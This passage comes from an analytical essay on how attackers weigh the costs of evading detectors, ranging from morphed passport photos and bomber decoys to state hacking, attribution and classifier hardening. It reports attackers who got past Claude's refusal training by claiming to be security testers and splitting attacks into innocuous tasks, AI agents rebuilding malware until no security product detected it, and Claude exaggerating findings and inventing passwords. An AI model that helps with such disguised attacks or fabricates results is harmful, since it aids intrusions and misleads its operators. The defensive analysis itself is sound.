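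Specialised morph detectors come in two kinds. A single-image detector checks the suspect photograph alone for traces of blending. A two-image detector compares the suspect photograph with one known to be genuine, such as one taken at the border. The table shows their results in NIST's tests.

| Reported | Detector | False alarms | Morphs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Single-image | 1% | Under 12%, with one exception |
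| 2020 | Two-image, best | 10% | At least 84% |
| 2025 | Single-image, best, familiar morphing software | 1% | Up to 100% |
| 2025 | Single-image, unfamiliar software | Not given | Can be well below 40% |
| 2025 | Two-image, best | Not given | 72% to 90% |
| 2026 | Two-image, one of the leaders | 1% | About 72% |

The 2020 figures come from *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020), the 2025 figures from NIST, and the last from Biometric Update. The exception in 2020 was a detector from the University of Bologna that caught 95% of morphs made with the university's own method. When the researchers printed the same images and scanned them back in, as happens with postal applications, the detector missed far more. Single-image detectors still have this weakness, which helps forgers who use unusual software.

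When nearly all travellers are honest, a detector with a false alarm rate of one in 100 stops far more honest people than attackers. Suppose one traveller in 10,000 carries a morph. Out of a million travellers, a detector with the 2026 figures would catch 72 of the 100 morphs and stop 9,999 honest people, so only about one alarm in 140 would be real. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, the running results page for these tests, now ranks detectors at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, which would still stop about 3,000 honest people. Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* reports that the best detectors have rates close to 2% for both missed morphs and false alarms, but only on low-quality morphs.

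Mei Ngan of NIST sensibly suggests running detectors in the background at first and investigating flagged cases afterwards. This weakens deterrence, because a traveller whose passport is flagged will have crossed the border before anyone investigates.

### What the 2025 guidance recommends

Ngan and Grother tie the morph detector's threshold to staffing. A passport office that expects few morphs might set it so that its reviewers can handle the daily number of false alarms. An office that takes applications from people's phones might set a lower threshold and send everyone flagged to a counter for a new photograph. An airport with automatic gates could skip the check for passports from countries that take the photograph themselves.

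If a two-image detector flags a traveller, an officer could carry out a second inspection with a new, high-quality live photograph. The officer would compare the passport picture with both live pictures and look for moles, scars or ear shapes that do not match. If the passport also holds fingerprints, they can settle most doubts, because officials usually collect fingerprints in person. A dishonest traveller cannot leave during these checks, which take up some of an honest traveller's time.

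Being flagged at a passport office has milder consequences. Under the guidance, staff should reject the application, keep the photograph as evidence of possible fraud and ask for a new, trusted picture. An accomplice might lose only the fee, and the traveller isn't there. Without prosecutions, the loss is close to replaceable for a seller who has other accomplices.

NIST and Europol agree that the best protection is to keep morphs out of passports. NIST recommends taking the photo in front of an official, or with equipment that sends it straight to the passport office. Europol also wants in-person enrolment, along with better records of attempted attacks so that police can follow trends. Germany has put photo kiosks in municipal offices. Controlling how photos are taken is much more promising than building a better detector, because it removes the opportunity to submit a morph, whatever software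 the forger uses. But it takes effect slowly because many passports are valid for ten years. A morph accepted the year before the kiosks arrived could stay in use for most of a decade.

### Why would a traveller take the risk?

The alternatives may be worse. A person who cannot get a visa can stay at home, apply again, cross a border on foot or by sea at some danger to their life, or try to deceive the border check. Europol gives prices and results for some methods of deception:

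| Method | Price | Evidence | What an officer might find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic silicone mask | About €25 | A young man boarded a flight from Hong Kong to Canada in 2010 | The mask, or young hands below an old face |
| Custom silicone mask | About $3,000 | Up to 57% success against simple face recognition in research | The mask |
| Altered fingerprints | $9,000 on average | Cases at the Japanese border in 2009 | Scars, or film on the fingers |
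| Morph in a genuine passport | Not given | People accept most of them in experiments | A portrait that is slightly off |

The man in the mask shows why it matters where an attempt fails. He had already passed the checks in Hong Kong when a flight attendant noticed that his hands did not match his face, and he claimed asylum when he reached Canada. Someone whose goal is to arrive and ask for protection may lose little if discovered after landing but everything if discovered at departure.

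A simple rule covers these cases. Let p₀ be the chance of reaching the goal without the trick and p₁ the chance with it. V is the attack value, c is the price of the trick, q is the probability that someone notices it, and m is the marginal failure cost. For someone who looks only at averages, the trick is worthwhile if

(p₁ − p₀)V > c + q·m

A check that deters one traveller can have no effect on another in the same queue, as an example with invented amounts shows. Both travellers have no chance without a false passport, pay $5,000 for one and are caught whenever it fails. For the first, arriving is worth $50,000 and arrest would be as bad as losing $100,000, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the passport works at least 70% of the time. The second is fleeing a war. Arriving might be worth $200,000 to them, and being sent back might leave them only $20,000 worse off than never having left,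 so the attempt is worthwhile if the passport works more than about 11% of the time.

When border police arrest a customer, the seller loses only one passport and perhaps some reputation, and can sell another package the next day. The seller also knows how often the passports work, while the buyer probably has to rely on what the seller says, so some buyers may have accepted a risk they would have refused if they had known the odds.

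### Officers under false names

Intelligence services have the same problem at borders, and they plan further ahead. An officer could once travel under several names and discard each one with its passport. When a border control system stores the officer's fingerprints or face under one name, it connects that name to the next one the officer uses there.

Public information about how intelligence officers deal with biometric border checks comes mostly from leaks and former officials, and much of it is old. In 2012 the journalist Jeff Stein reported in *Wired* that a CIA veteran believed an alias could be used only once in a country with such checks, since the officer could not return under another name. A CIA paper from the same year, which WikiLeaks published in 2014, described Europe's border systems as a minimal threat at the time because they were aimed at illegal migrants and criminals.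 It predicted that planned systems that would also register American visitors would be more of a problem. The European Union began to introduce one of these, the Entry/Exit System, in October 2025. It records the faces and fingerprints of short-term visitors from outside the EU.

Intelligence services can adapt without fooling any classifier. They can have each officer use only one name per country, send people under their real names with a credible job, or meet their sources somewhere with weaker checks. These options all take time or reduce flexibility, but none risks an officer being caught at a counter with film on their fingertips. No public evidence shows how often services choose each option, and a successful false identity would not appear in any record.

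Attackers can also be penalized after they get past a border check. In 2010 a team of assassins entered Dubai on fraudulent foreign passports and killed a Hamas commander. They escaped, but the police traced their movements from surveillance video and published their passport photographs. Britain, some of whose passports the team had copied, expelled an Israeli diplomat. Although the border check had failed completely, the recordings made more than two dozen identities, and probably the faces that went with them, useless for future operations.

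### Tyres on bombers

In September 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers at the Engels air base with car tyres laid across their wings. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used them as an example of how to confuse image recognition. Moore said many vision models have difficulty identifying a plane from above with tyres on its wings.

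The explanation is plausible because a model trained on pictures of bare aircraft relies on their outline and surface, and tyres break up both. A missile that compares its camera picture with a stored one would also find a weaker match. Research on civilian cars gives some support, although it tested patches designed by optimisation, and the tyres were presumably arranged without it. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) fitted three cars with printed patches and filmed them from the air, and the detector's score fell to between about 20% and 75% of its normal level. The design that worked best in simulation was not the best on the real cars.

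Moore did not describe any missile that had missed because of tyres. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones launched from trucks, and videos showed some of them coming down on bombers with tyres on their wings. The videos are evidence against the tyres' value as armour, but they reveal little about the tyres' effect on image matching, because people steered the drones by video and, according to Ukraine's security service, software took over only when the connection failed.

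Suppose a bomber is worth $100 million and a load of old tyres costs $1,000. If the tyres fail to confuse the missile, it hits an aircraft it would have hit anyway, so m is practically zero. By the rule above, the tyres are worthwhile if they raise the bomber's chance of survival by just one in 100,000. A commander who thinks the tyres might work therefore has enough reason to use them, so an air force's use of a trick is very weak evidence that it works.

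Travellers who pay for a passport with a morphed photo and risk arrest by using it must at least believe it has a substantial chance of working.

### Marines under a cardboard box

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a robot's detection system on Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and asked eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled the whole way, and one walked disguised in branches from a fir tree.

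The system missed these Marines because it had learned what walking Marines look like, and they didn't look like that. They needed neither a copy of the model nor any queries to it. Owners whose training data contain only people behaving normally should expect the same result, and can test for it in an afternoon with a few inventive colleagues.

The test is weak evidence of the true detection rate. Even if the eight attempts had been independent, zero detections would be compatible with a rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence, and they were not fully independent because two of the pairs moved together. More importantly, the Marines risked nothing if they were detected. On a real approach, a soldier who somersaults across open ground gives up speed, cover and the ability to shoot back, and a human sentry would notice a moving box. The trick would therefore make failure much more dangerous,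 which the test did not capture, and it would make sense only against a robot with no people watching.

### Decoys and AI-guided weapons

Decoys do the opposite of evasion, because their owners want a false alarm that makes the enemy fire at a worthless target. In August 2022 the *Washington Post* reported, citing Ukrainian officials, that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The officials had an interest in making this claim, and outsiders could hardly check it. But decoys can be worth building even if they usually fail. If a copy costs $10,000 and a missile $1 million, drawing one missile with every 100 copies costs the enemy as much as it costs the decoys' owner, before counting the real launcher that the missile did not hit.

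When the enemy recognises a decoy, the side that placed it normally loses only what the decoy cost. But an unconvincing decoy near the real target may lead the enemy to search the area more closely. A sticker worn on a hat to fool face recognition can likewise draw attention to the wearer.

AI-guided weapons change which tricks are useful. Many Ukrainian drones now have software that guides them through the last part of the flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that this software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. In the simpler systems, a human pilot picks the target on a screen and the software tracks that part of the picture until impact, without having to identify the target as a plane. Tyres that confuse a plane detector should do little against such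 software, but a wooden decoy launcher can still work if the pilot mistakes it for a real one.

A weapon that searches for targets without a pilot is easier to fool with odd shapes and textures. It is also harder to study from outside because neither army publishes its failures. An attacker that obtains pictures of aircraft with tyres can add them to the weapon's training data, so the tyres may have worked for a while in 2023 and then stopped working, with no outward sign of the change.

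### Comparing what failure adds

| Who | Without the trick | If the trick fails | Marginal failure cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protester in patterned clothes | The camera identifies them | The camera identifies them, and people stare | Low, or even a benefit |
| Fugitive in the same clothes | May pass unnoticed in a crowd | A guard stops them | High |
| Traveller with a morphed passport | Stays at home | Arrest, return, perhaps a ban | High, but lower for someone in danger at home |
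| Seller of the passport | No sale | Loses a passport and a customer | Low |
| Intelligence officer with a second name | Cannot enter under that name | Exposure of both names, perhaps arrest | Very high |
| Air force with tyres on its bombers | The missile hits | The missile hits | Almost none |

The bomber faces the most severe penalty on this list because it alone would be destroyed, but its owner has the least reason to hesitate. An armed force should expect its opponents to try every inexpensive trick against its recognition software, including silly ones, and no improvement in the software's accuracy will discourage them. A border agency can expect fewer attempts, mostly from people who have poor alternatives or misjudge the odds.

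The evidence that a trick worked is weakest for the tricks that cost least to try. To find out whether tyres protect aircraft, someone would have to compare missiles fired at bombers of the same type with and without tyres on them, and the two sides that hold those records both have reasons to keep them secret. The evidence on morphed passport photos is biased towards failures, because border police can count only the ones they catch.

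## How much exposure do state-sponsored intruders accept?

A state-sponsored group's budget, patience and tolerance for exposure can vary independently. Its budget is the money, staff and computing it can use. Its patience is how long it will wait for a better moment. Its tolerance for exposure is how large a detection penalty it will risk. That penalty depends partly on whether the victim can name the state behind the intrusion or only notices it. People often overlook these distinctions when they assume that state hackers risk little if an attack fails, or that making an intrusion require more resources will not stop a government because its resources are unlimited.

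A rich intelligence service may call off an operation that would embarrass its foreign minister during trade talks, while a poor one under heavy sanctions may steal openly because it has few trading partners left to lose.

### When to use a tool that may not survive

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled patience. Their attacker owns a tool for getting into one target, for example a program that exploits a zero-day, a software flaw the manufacturer does not know about. Using the tool may give it away. Keeping it in reserve is risky too, since the target may find and fix the flaw in the meantime. Two probabilities describe the tool:

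- Stealth, S, is the chance that the tool still works next year if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the chance that it still works next year if the attacker does not.

Each year the attacker sees the current stakes s, which are what a successful use of the tool would be worth now. The attacker knows how likely various stakes are in later years, but not when they will occur. The attacker uses the tool whenever s reaches a threshold T. A gain next year is worth w times the same gain today, where w is typically about 0.9.

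Let F be the probability that the stakes reach T in a given year, and G the average stakes when they do. The tool's long-run value V is then

V = F(G + wSV) + (1 − F)wPV

In a year of use, the attacker collects G and keeps the tool with probability S. In a year of waiting, the attacker collects nothing and keeps it with probability P. Solving for V gives

V = FG / [1 − wP + Fw(P − S)]

The best threshold follows from comparing the two choices in a single year. Using the tool brings s + wSV and waiting brings wPV, so the attacker should use it if

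s ≥ w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the added risk of losing the tool multiplied by what the tool would be worth next year.

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, with P = 0.8 and S = 0.4. With a threshold of 3, F is 4/6 and G is 4.5, so V = 3/0.52 = 5.77. The right-hand side is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77 = 2.08. The attacker should wait at stakes of 1 or 2 and act at 3 or more, which confirms that 3 is the right threshold.

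The table shows V for every threshold. In the third column, each use also carries an expected political penalty of 2. In the last column, the stakes double at each step, from 1 to 32.

| Threshold (doubling stakes) | Stakes 1 to 6 | Same, with a penalty of 2 per use | Doubling stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1) | 5.47 | 2.34 | 16.41 |
| 2 (2) | 5.75 | 2.87 | 17.82 |
| 3 (4) | **5.77** | 3.21 | 19.23 |
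| 4 (8) | 5.43 | **3.26** | **20.29** |
| 5 (16) | 4.58 | 2.92 | 20.00 |
| 6 (32) | 2.94 | 1.96 | 15.69 |

The penalty, the more uneven stakes and high persistence all make the attacker wait for a better occasion. High stealth encourages early use because the tool will probably survive being used. The attacker doesn't need precise estimates, since choosing a threshold of 2 instead of 3 in the basic case loses less than 1% of the tool's value.

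Budget matters once the attacker can replace a lost tool, although these formulas omit it. If a replacement costs r, which is less than V, the attacker loses only r when the tool is lost and should use it when s ≥ w(P − S)r. With r = 1, the right-hand side in the example falls to 0.36, and the attacker uses the tool every year. A large budget can therefore make a state less patient and easier to notice, provided that exposure brings no serious political penalty.

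Axelrod and Iliev applied their model to several cases. Stuxnet, a worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, relied on four zero-days. Fixing those flaws could have disabled it, so its persistence was probably low, but it was stealthy enough to avoid detection for 17 months. Under the model, the best choice is to use such a tool early, as apparently happened. An Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco had little stealth. It reached 30,000 workstations, and the company finished cleaning up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev's explanation is that Iran's leaders felt they had to respond quickly to Stuxnet.

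Axelrod and Iliev also use the model to criticise an attacker's timing. In 2010 China stopped exporting rare earths to Japan during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. China's near monopoly might have lasted for years if it had not been used this way, but importers reacted by investing in other sources. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited until the stakes were higher.

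These cases are a weak test, because nobody measured the stealth, persistence or stakes beforehand. If an attack that fits the formula counts as support and one that doesn't counts as the attacker's mistake, hardly any case could count against the formula. The paper is more useful as a warning to defenders that a quiet period reveals little about what an attacker could do, since the attacker may be saving its best tools for a crisis.

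The same applies to a stored method for evading a classifier. Frequent retraining lowers the method's persistence, so a patient attacker has reason to use it sooner and on a less important target.

### What uncertain attribution does to deterrence

A state that expects to be noticed may still hope that the victim will blame someone else. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model several possible attackers and a defender who sees only imperfect clues. The defender can miss an attack, perceive one that never happened, or blame the wrong state. In this model, attacker i attacks if the benefit exceeds

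x*ᵢ = Σ_z [πᵢ(z) − π₀(z)] · rᵢ(z)

Here z runs over the possible clues, πᵢ(z) is the probability of seeing clue z after an attack by i, and π₀(z) is the probability of seeing it when nobody has attacked. The last term, rᵢ(z), is the probability that the defender retaliates against i after seeing the clue. Benefits are measured in units of the harm from retaliation, so the sum is how much attacking raises the attacker's chance of suffering retaliation.

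If one state becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every attack and suspects the others less. The others then have less to fear, so they attack more often too. American officials say that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a convenient cover because it already had a reputation for such attacks.

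Better forensics can make this worse, as an example from the paper shows. A single attacker gains a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation, and the defender retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure it was attacked. A suspicious trace appears after 75% of attacks and 25% of the time when there was no attack. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks on a quarter of its opportunities and the defender retaliates after two thirds of the traces.

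Now suppose the defender learns to recognise code that proves the attacker's guilt, and finds it after 25% of attacks. Another 50% of attacks leave only the old, ambiguous trace. A trace without the code is now weaker evidence against the attacker, because a real attack might well have left the code too. The defender retaliates after only a third of the ambiguous traces, and the attacker attacks on a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

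Other improvements always help in this model, including reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks in a way that clearly identifies the attacker. Baliga and colleagues also advise a defender who can commit to a policy in advance to threaten more retaliation against the states it can most easily deter, even if others are more aggressive. Once those states attack less, the others have a harder time passing off their own attacks as someone else's.

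Knowing the attacker's identity is not enough if the victim can't do anything about it. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, argue that an attacker whom public blame would not hurt should always attack. If blame would hurt the attacker and the victim is ready to blame it, the attacker should attack only if the gain exceeds the loss from blame.

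A victim who is unsure which kind it faces should blame the attacker if the probability that blame will hurt exceeds

v* = (C − n)/(g + C)

where C is the cost of blaming an attacker who then shrugs it off, n the cost of staying silent, and g the gain from blame that hurts. With C = 6, n = 2 and g = 4, the victim needs to be 40% sure. If a public outcry raises the cost of silence to 5, 10% is enough. The outcry makes a public accusation more likely without making the attacker any more vulnerable to it.

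The model helps explain why governments sometimes keep quiet about attackers they have identified. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility in Syria, Syria did not immediately admit that the attack had happened. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from better attribution alone, and should try to reduce the attacker's gain or increase the harm the attacker suffers from being blamed. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) are slightly more optimistic in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*. In some equilibria of their model, a defender that cannot attribute attacks reliably can still deter them by signalling that it can retaliate.

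### What exposure cost four kinds of campaign

In February 2024 US agencies and their allies warned that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had entered communications, energy, transport and water networks, and had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. The choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage, and the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. The threshold model predicts this kind of patience when a rare event, such as a war, accounts for most of the stakes.

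Volt Typhoon mostly used administration tools already on its victims' computers. These gave security software little to recognise, and the group lost nothing of its own if defenders blocked them. It also hid its traffic behind hijacked home and office routers until the FBI, with a court's permission, removed the group's software from hundreds of them. Security researchers reported later in 2024 that the router network had returned. The group lost some access and equipment through exposure, but there is no public sign that it gave up.

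Chinese espionage against companies has been much easier to notice. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking American firms, and in September 2015 the two governments agreed not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye found a sharp fall in Chinese intrusions over this period. The fall began before the agreement, and China was also reorganising its armed forces at the time, so the indictment was at most one cause. By the end of 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

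*Dark models* (Kang Lee, 2026) describes a more recent case, a group the FBI calls QTFY, which built a scanning platform and a network of relays to disguise where its traffic came from. The group worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included China's army and Ministry of State Security. It operated from May 2018, and its targets included American energy laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. The Justice Department seized its domains in August 2026. By then the group had used the system for eight years, and the ministry can presumably hire another contractor.

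North Korea's calculation is the easiest to follow because it hacks for money. In February 2025 its hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI named North Korea five days later. The United States had already charged North Korean hackers in 2018 and 2021, which evidently did not stop the thefts. North Korea is already under heavy sanctions, so it has little to lose from another public accusation.

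North Koreans also take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. A US indictment in December 2024 charged 14 people with earning at least $88 million this way over about six years. A fired worker can apply elsewhere, so North Korea can replace the lost job. As with morphed passports, the organiser passes the worst risk to someone else, in this case to helpers abroad. Christina Chapman kept company laptops at her home so that the workers seemed to be in the United States, and in July 2025 an American court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

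Russian sabotage is the most conspicuous of the four, because people notice a blackout. In October 2020 the United States indicted six GRU officers for cutting off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, attacking the Winter Olympics, and releasing NotPetya, destructive software that cost just three of its victims nearly $1 billion. Despite the indictment, the same unit caused another power cut in Ukraine in October 2022, during a wave of missile strikes. By then Russia was at war, and being named for one more attack did it little further diplomatic harm.

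All of these states made some effort to avoid exposure. Volt Typhoon and QTFY paid for relays, North Korean workers maintained false identities, and the GRU planted clues pointing to North Korea. But the public record overrepresents groups that went ahead despite the risk, because an operation that a government cancelled for fear of exposure leaves no indictment.

### Did they fool people or classifiers?

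Most of these campaigns are evidence of how attackers deceive people or exploit ordinary software flaws. The Bybit thieves got employees to approve what looked like a routine transfer. North Korean job applicants have to convince recruiters. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) reports that the company banned accounts that produced material for deceptive job applications. The company could not determine the users' nationality, but their behaviour matched the North Korean schemes.

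Volt Typhoon uses normal administration tools, which would make it difficult for a classifier to tell its activity from an employee's. But public accounts rarely cover whether a victim had a trained model monitoring its network, so readers cannot tell from them how often state intruders got past one.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the closest case to evasion in the strict sense. A Russian-speaking espionage group, labelled GTG-20006, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malicious software. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the software until no product detected it. Security products combine trained models with lists of known malicious files, and Anthropic does not say which of these the agents had to evade. Some of the group's programs also blocked security updates to the victim's computer so that it would not receive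 information about newly recognised malware.

### State-linked users of AI models

Companies that sell access to AI models can see some state-linked activity directly. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, a group the company attributes to the Chinese state. In September 2025 the group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. It succeeded in a handful of cases.

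The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also divided each attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. Anthropic had trained the model to refuse such work, but these methods got around that training for long enough to launch the campaign. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and Anthropic banned accounts as it found them over the next ten days. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks.

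The 2026 report covers several more groups, including GTG-20006. Anthropic's attribution of this group is consistent with public reporting that links it to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine or military drones. In one operation it took over hotels' guest Wi-Fi to reach travellers' devices.

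The United States publicly blamed that intelligence service in April 2021 for an earlier espionage campaign and imposed sanctions on Russia. If the group is linked to the service, it has kept operating despite five years of exposure.

Another group, GTG-10007, worked in Chinese, probably from Changsha, and targeted roughly fifty organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates. Its agents searched security appliances for unknown flaws around the clock and reported more than a dozen possible ones in one month. Some of the information it collected matched state intelligence priorities, but Anthropic does not say that the group worked for the government, and all of its hands-on intrusions were against victims in China.

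OpenAI's disclosures have dealt largely with propaganda. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports a ban on accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian content network. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, covers banned accounts that had promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel.

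Such users can usually replace a banned account. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably of Russian origin, that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to make material that seemed meant for other companies' models. Attackers lose even less from a ban when the account is stolen. Anthropic found criminals and a political hacker running attacks with AI accounts stolen from legitimate customers, who paid for the computing and appeared to be responsible for the activity.

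These reports are the most direct evidence available, but they come from companies with a commercial interest in looking vigilant. Each company sees only the activity on its own models, and Anthropic says it chose its 2026 cases because they were notable.

### What AI agents do to labour and speed

Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the 2025 campaign. Finding and exploiting a weakness took the agent one to four hours and a person two to ten minutes. Extracting a database took the agent two to six hours and a person five to twenty minutes.

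Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking into 30 organisations used to take 1,200 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour. If people now do 10% to 20% of that work and computers do the rest, the labour cost falls from $120,000 to between $12,000 and $24,000, plus the price of the computing. A government that badly wanted the information would have paid the old price anyway. The saving matters more for the thousands of less valuable targets that previously weren't worth a week of skilled work, and for groups that could never have hired the staff.

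Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

Lee describes a four-day attack in Taiwan in July 2026 in which up to eight agents built from freely available software mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their volume of attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development.

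AI also makes burned tools easier to replace, because agents like those of GTG-20006 rewrite them. In the threshold model, this lowers the replacement price r, so the model predicts that such groups will use their tools more freely and against less important targets.

### Noisier, or harder to punish?

Observers disagree about how using AI agents affects an intruder's exposure. The 2025 campaign supports those who expect agents to make intruders easier to detect. Its agents sent several requests a second, a rate no human could match, and their persistence exposed them. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, calls that approach error-prone and noisy, though sometimes successful.

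Uren contrasts it with SilkParasite, a group that the security company Bitdefender links to China with medium confidence. SilkParasite used AI to support quiet espionage against governments in Central Asia. It had seven families of remote-access programs, five of them previously unknown. Investigators often attribute an attack by noticing that its code resembles that of an earlier one, which is much harder if a group can produce a new family whenever it likes.

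Anthropic adds that the skill shown in an operation no longer indicates who is behind it, since a lone hacker can now run a campaign that once needed a state's resources. In the attribution model of Baliga and colleagues, each existing attacker becomes less suspect when more aggressive attackers appear. The spread of these skills could therefore embolden states that previously held back.

Lee argues that Chinese models will make intrusions harder to punish. Their developers do not publish misuse reports as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and an attacker who runs a downloaded model on private computers has no account to ban. Lee's article is an opinion piece, but the Taiwan case fits its argument. Investigators discovered the attack and reconstructed much of it, but they could not tell which model the agents had used, and Taiwan's digital ministry named no culprit.

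The two positions are compatible, because one concerns whether an intrusion is noticed and the other whether the state behind it is named. Suppose a victim notices 10% of intrusions and can name the state behind 60% of those. If being named brings a diplomatic penalty of 100 units, the average penalty per intrusion is 6. If AI raises the share noticed to 20% but lowers the share of those attributed to 20%, the average penalty falls to 4, even though the intruder is noticed twice as often.

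Intruders face few consequences for being noticed in Taiwan. Its security bureau counted 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2025, up from 2.4 million the year before. Lee found that officials and businesspeople there discussed such numbers without alarm.

### Decoys, public naming and sanctions

Defenders can try to waste intruders' effort with honeypots. A honeypot is a decoy computer with no real function, so anyone who logs in is almost certainly an intruder. In *Make the Adversary Spend More*, Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026) propose judging decoys by an exchange rate, the attacker effort they waste divided by the resources the defender uses on them. Their design would keep a record of each intruder, so that someone who returns after a week finds the same files and the back door they left behind.

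They describe the attacker's reasons for continuing as

U = p·a·V − c

where p is the attacker's estimate of the chance of reaching the target, a (between 0 and 1) is how genuine and useful the attacker expects the material to be, V is the attack value and c the effort cost. A decoy can raise c, and it can also lower p and a by creating doubt.

A criminal who hopes to earn $100,000, with p = 10%, a = 0.9 and c = $5,000, has an expected gain of $4,000. A decoy that wastes another $5,000 of effort turns that into a loss of $1,000. For a state that values the same target at $50 million, the expected gain is about $4.5 million, and the same decoy barely changes it. Doubt has a larger effect, because fake documents that halve a also cut the state's expected gain by about half, although the attack is still worthwhile.

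Cantelli-Forti and colleagues conclude that when an adversary's mission gives a target practically unlimited value, decoys cannot make an attack take more resources than the target is worth. Decoys can still delay such an adversary and help defenders learn its methods. But few missions make a target that valuable, and a state with many possible targets may switch to another long before attacking the first stops being worthwhile.

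The prototype decoy imitates a server's command line and uses a language model for some of its answers. Handling routine commands with ordinary software and shortening the model's instructions cut the cost per session by about 63%, compared with a decoy that used the model for everything. The tests measured only the defender's side, not how much effort real attackers wasted, and the prototype did not yet remember individual intruders. Some models also revealed their internal reasoning in their answers, so an intruder would know the server was fake.

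Decoys may also cost attackers less as AI agents replace people, since an hour of an agent's work is cheap. But operators who already have to check for passwords an agent has invented would have more to check if a decoy supplied plausible false ones. Nobody has yet shown which effect is larger.

The best evidence that public naming and sanctions can work is the fall in Chinese commercial espionage around 2015. Edwards and colleagues mention it as a possible case of an attacker vulnerable to blame, and China had valuable trade with the United States to protect. But this is one case with several possible causes, and the effect lasted only a few years. No comparable drop followed the indictments of Russian and North Korean hackers, as the blame model predicts for states with less to lose, but nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been without the indictments.

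Publicly naming intruders can still make their work harder, even if it frightens no one. Governments and companies usually publish the addresses and malicious files they have found, so that other potential victims can block them. The intruder then loses the use of those tools against many targets at once, much as the seizure of booter websites made attacks harder for customers to buy. A list of known files is less useful against an intruder that rebuilds its tools automatically, as GTG-20006 did. Automatic rebuilding does less to replace a seized server or a stolen password that the victim has changed, so defenders can set intruders back for longer by seizing servers and changing passwords.

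## Can a classifier be trained against an attacker who counts costs?

Seizing an intruder's servers makes the next attack more expensive. A classifier's owner can try to raise attackers' costs in advance by training the model to rely on the features that cost them the most to change. This is a form of hardening, which means changing a model to make it harder to evade, usually by training it on manipulated inputs.

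### Cheap and expensive features

Suppose a social network wants to recognise spam accounts from two features, and half the accounts it examines are spam. The first feature is the share of posts that contain a link, which is 20% for honest accounts and 80% for spam accounts. The second is the share of links that lead to servers hosting many other advertised pages. That share is 40% for honest accounts and 60% for spam accounts, because spammers save money by reusing servers.

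A spammer can lower the first feature from 80% to 10% in an evening by posting harmless chatter. Lowering the second feature requires renting more servers, and the spammer can only afford to bring it down to 55%. A classifier that flags values above 50% on the second feature therefore catches every spammer.

Standard hardening would not find this threshold, because it assumes that the attacker can change every feature by the same amount, ε, and no value of ε makes the second feature look better than the first. If ε is 25 percentage points, the first feature looks safe, since spam accounts would still have links in 55% of their posts, while the second looks useless, since spammers could lower it to 35%. The trained model therefore relies on the first feature, and real spammers evade it. If the owner raises ε to 70 points to match how far spammers can really change the first feature, both features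 look useless and the model does no better than chance.

The cost of a change also depends on its direction. An attacker can easily remove a digital signature from a malicious program but would find it very hard to add a genuine one from Microsoft.

### Building costs into decision trees

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a training method that uses such differences. (This is not the Chen who worked on detecting similar queries.) A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether fewer than half of an account's posts contain links. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees, and security companies often use such models to detect malware, phishing and fraud.

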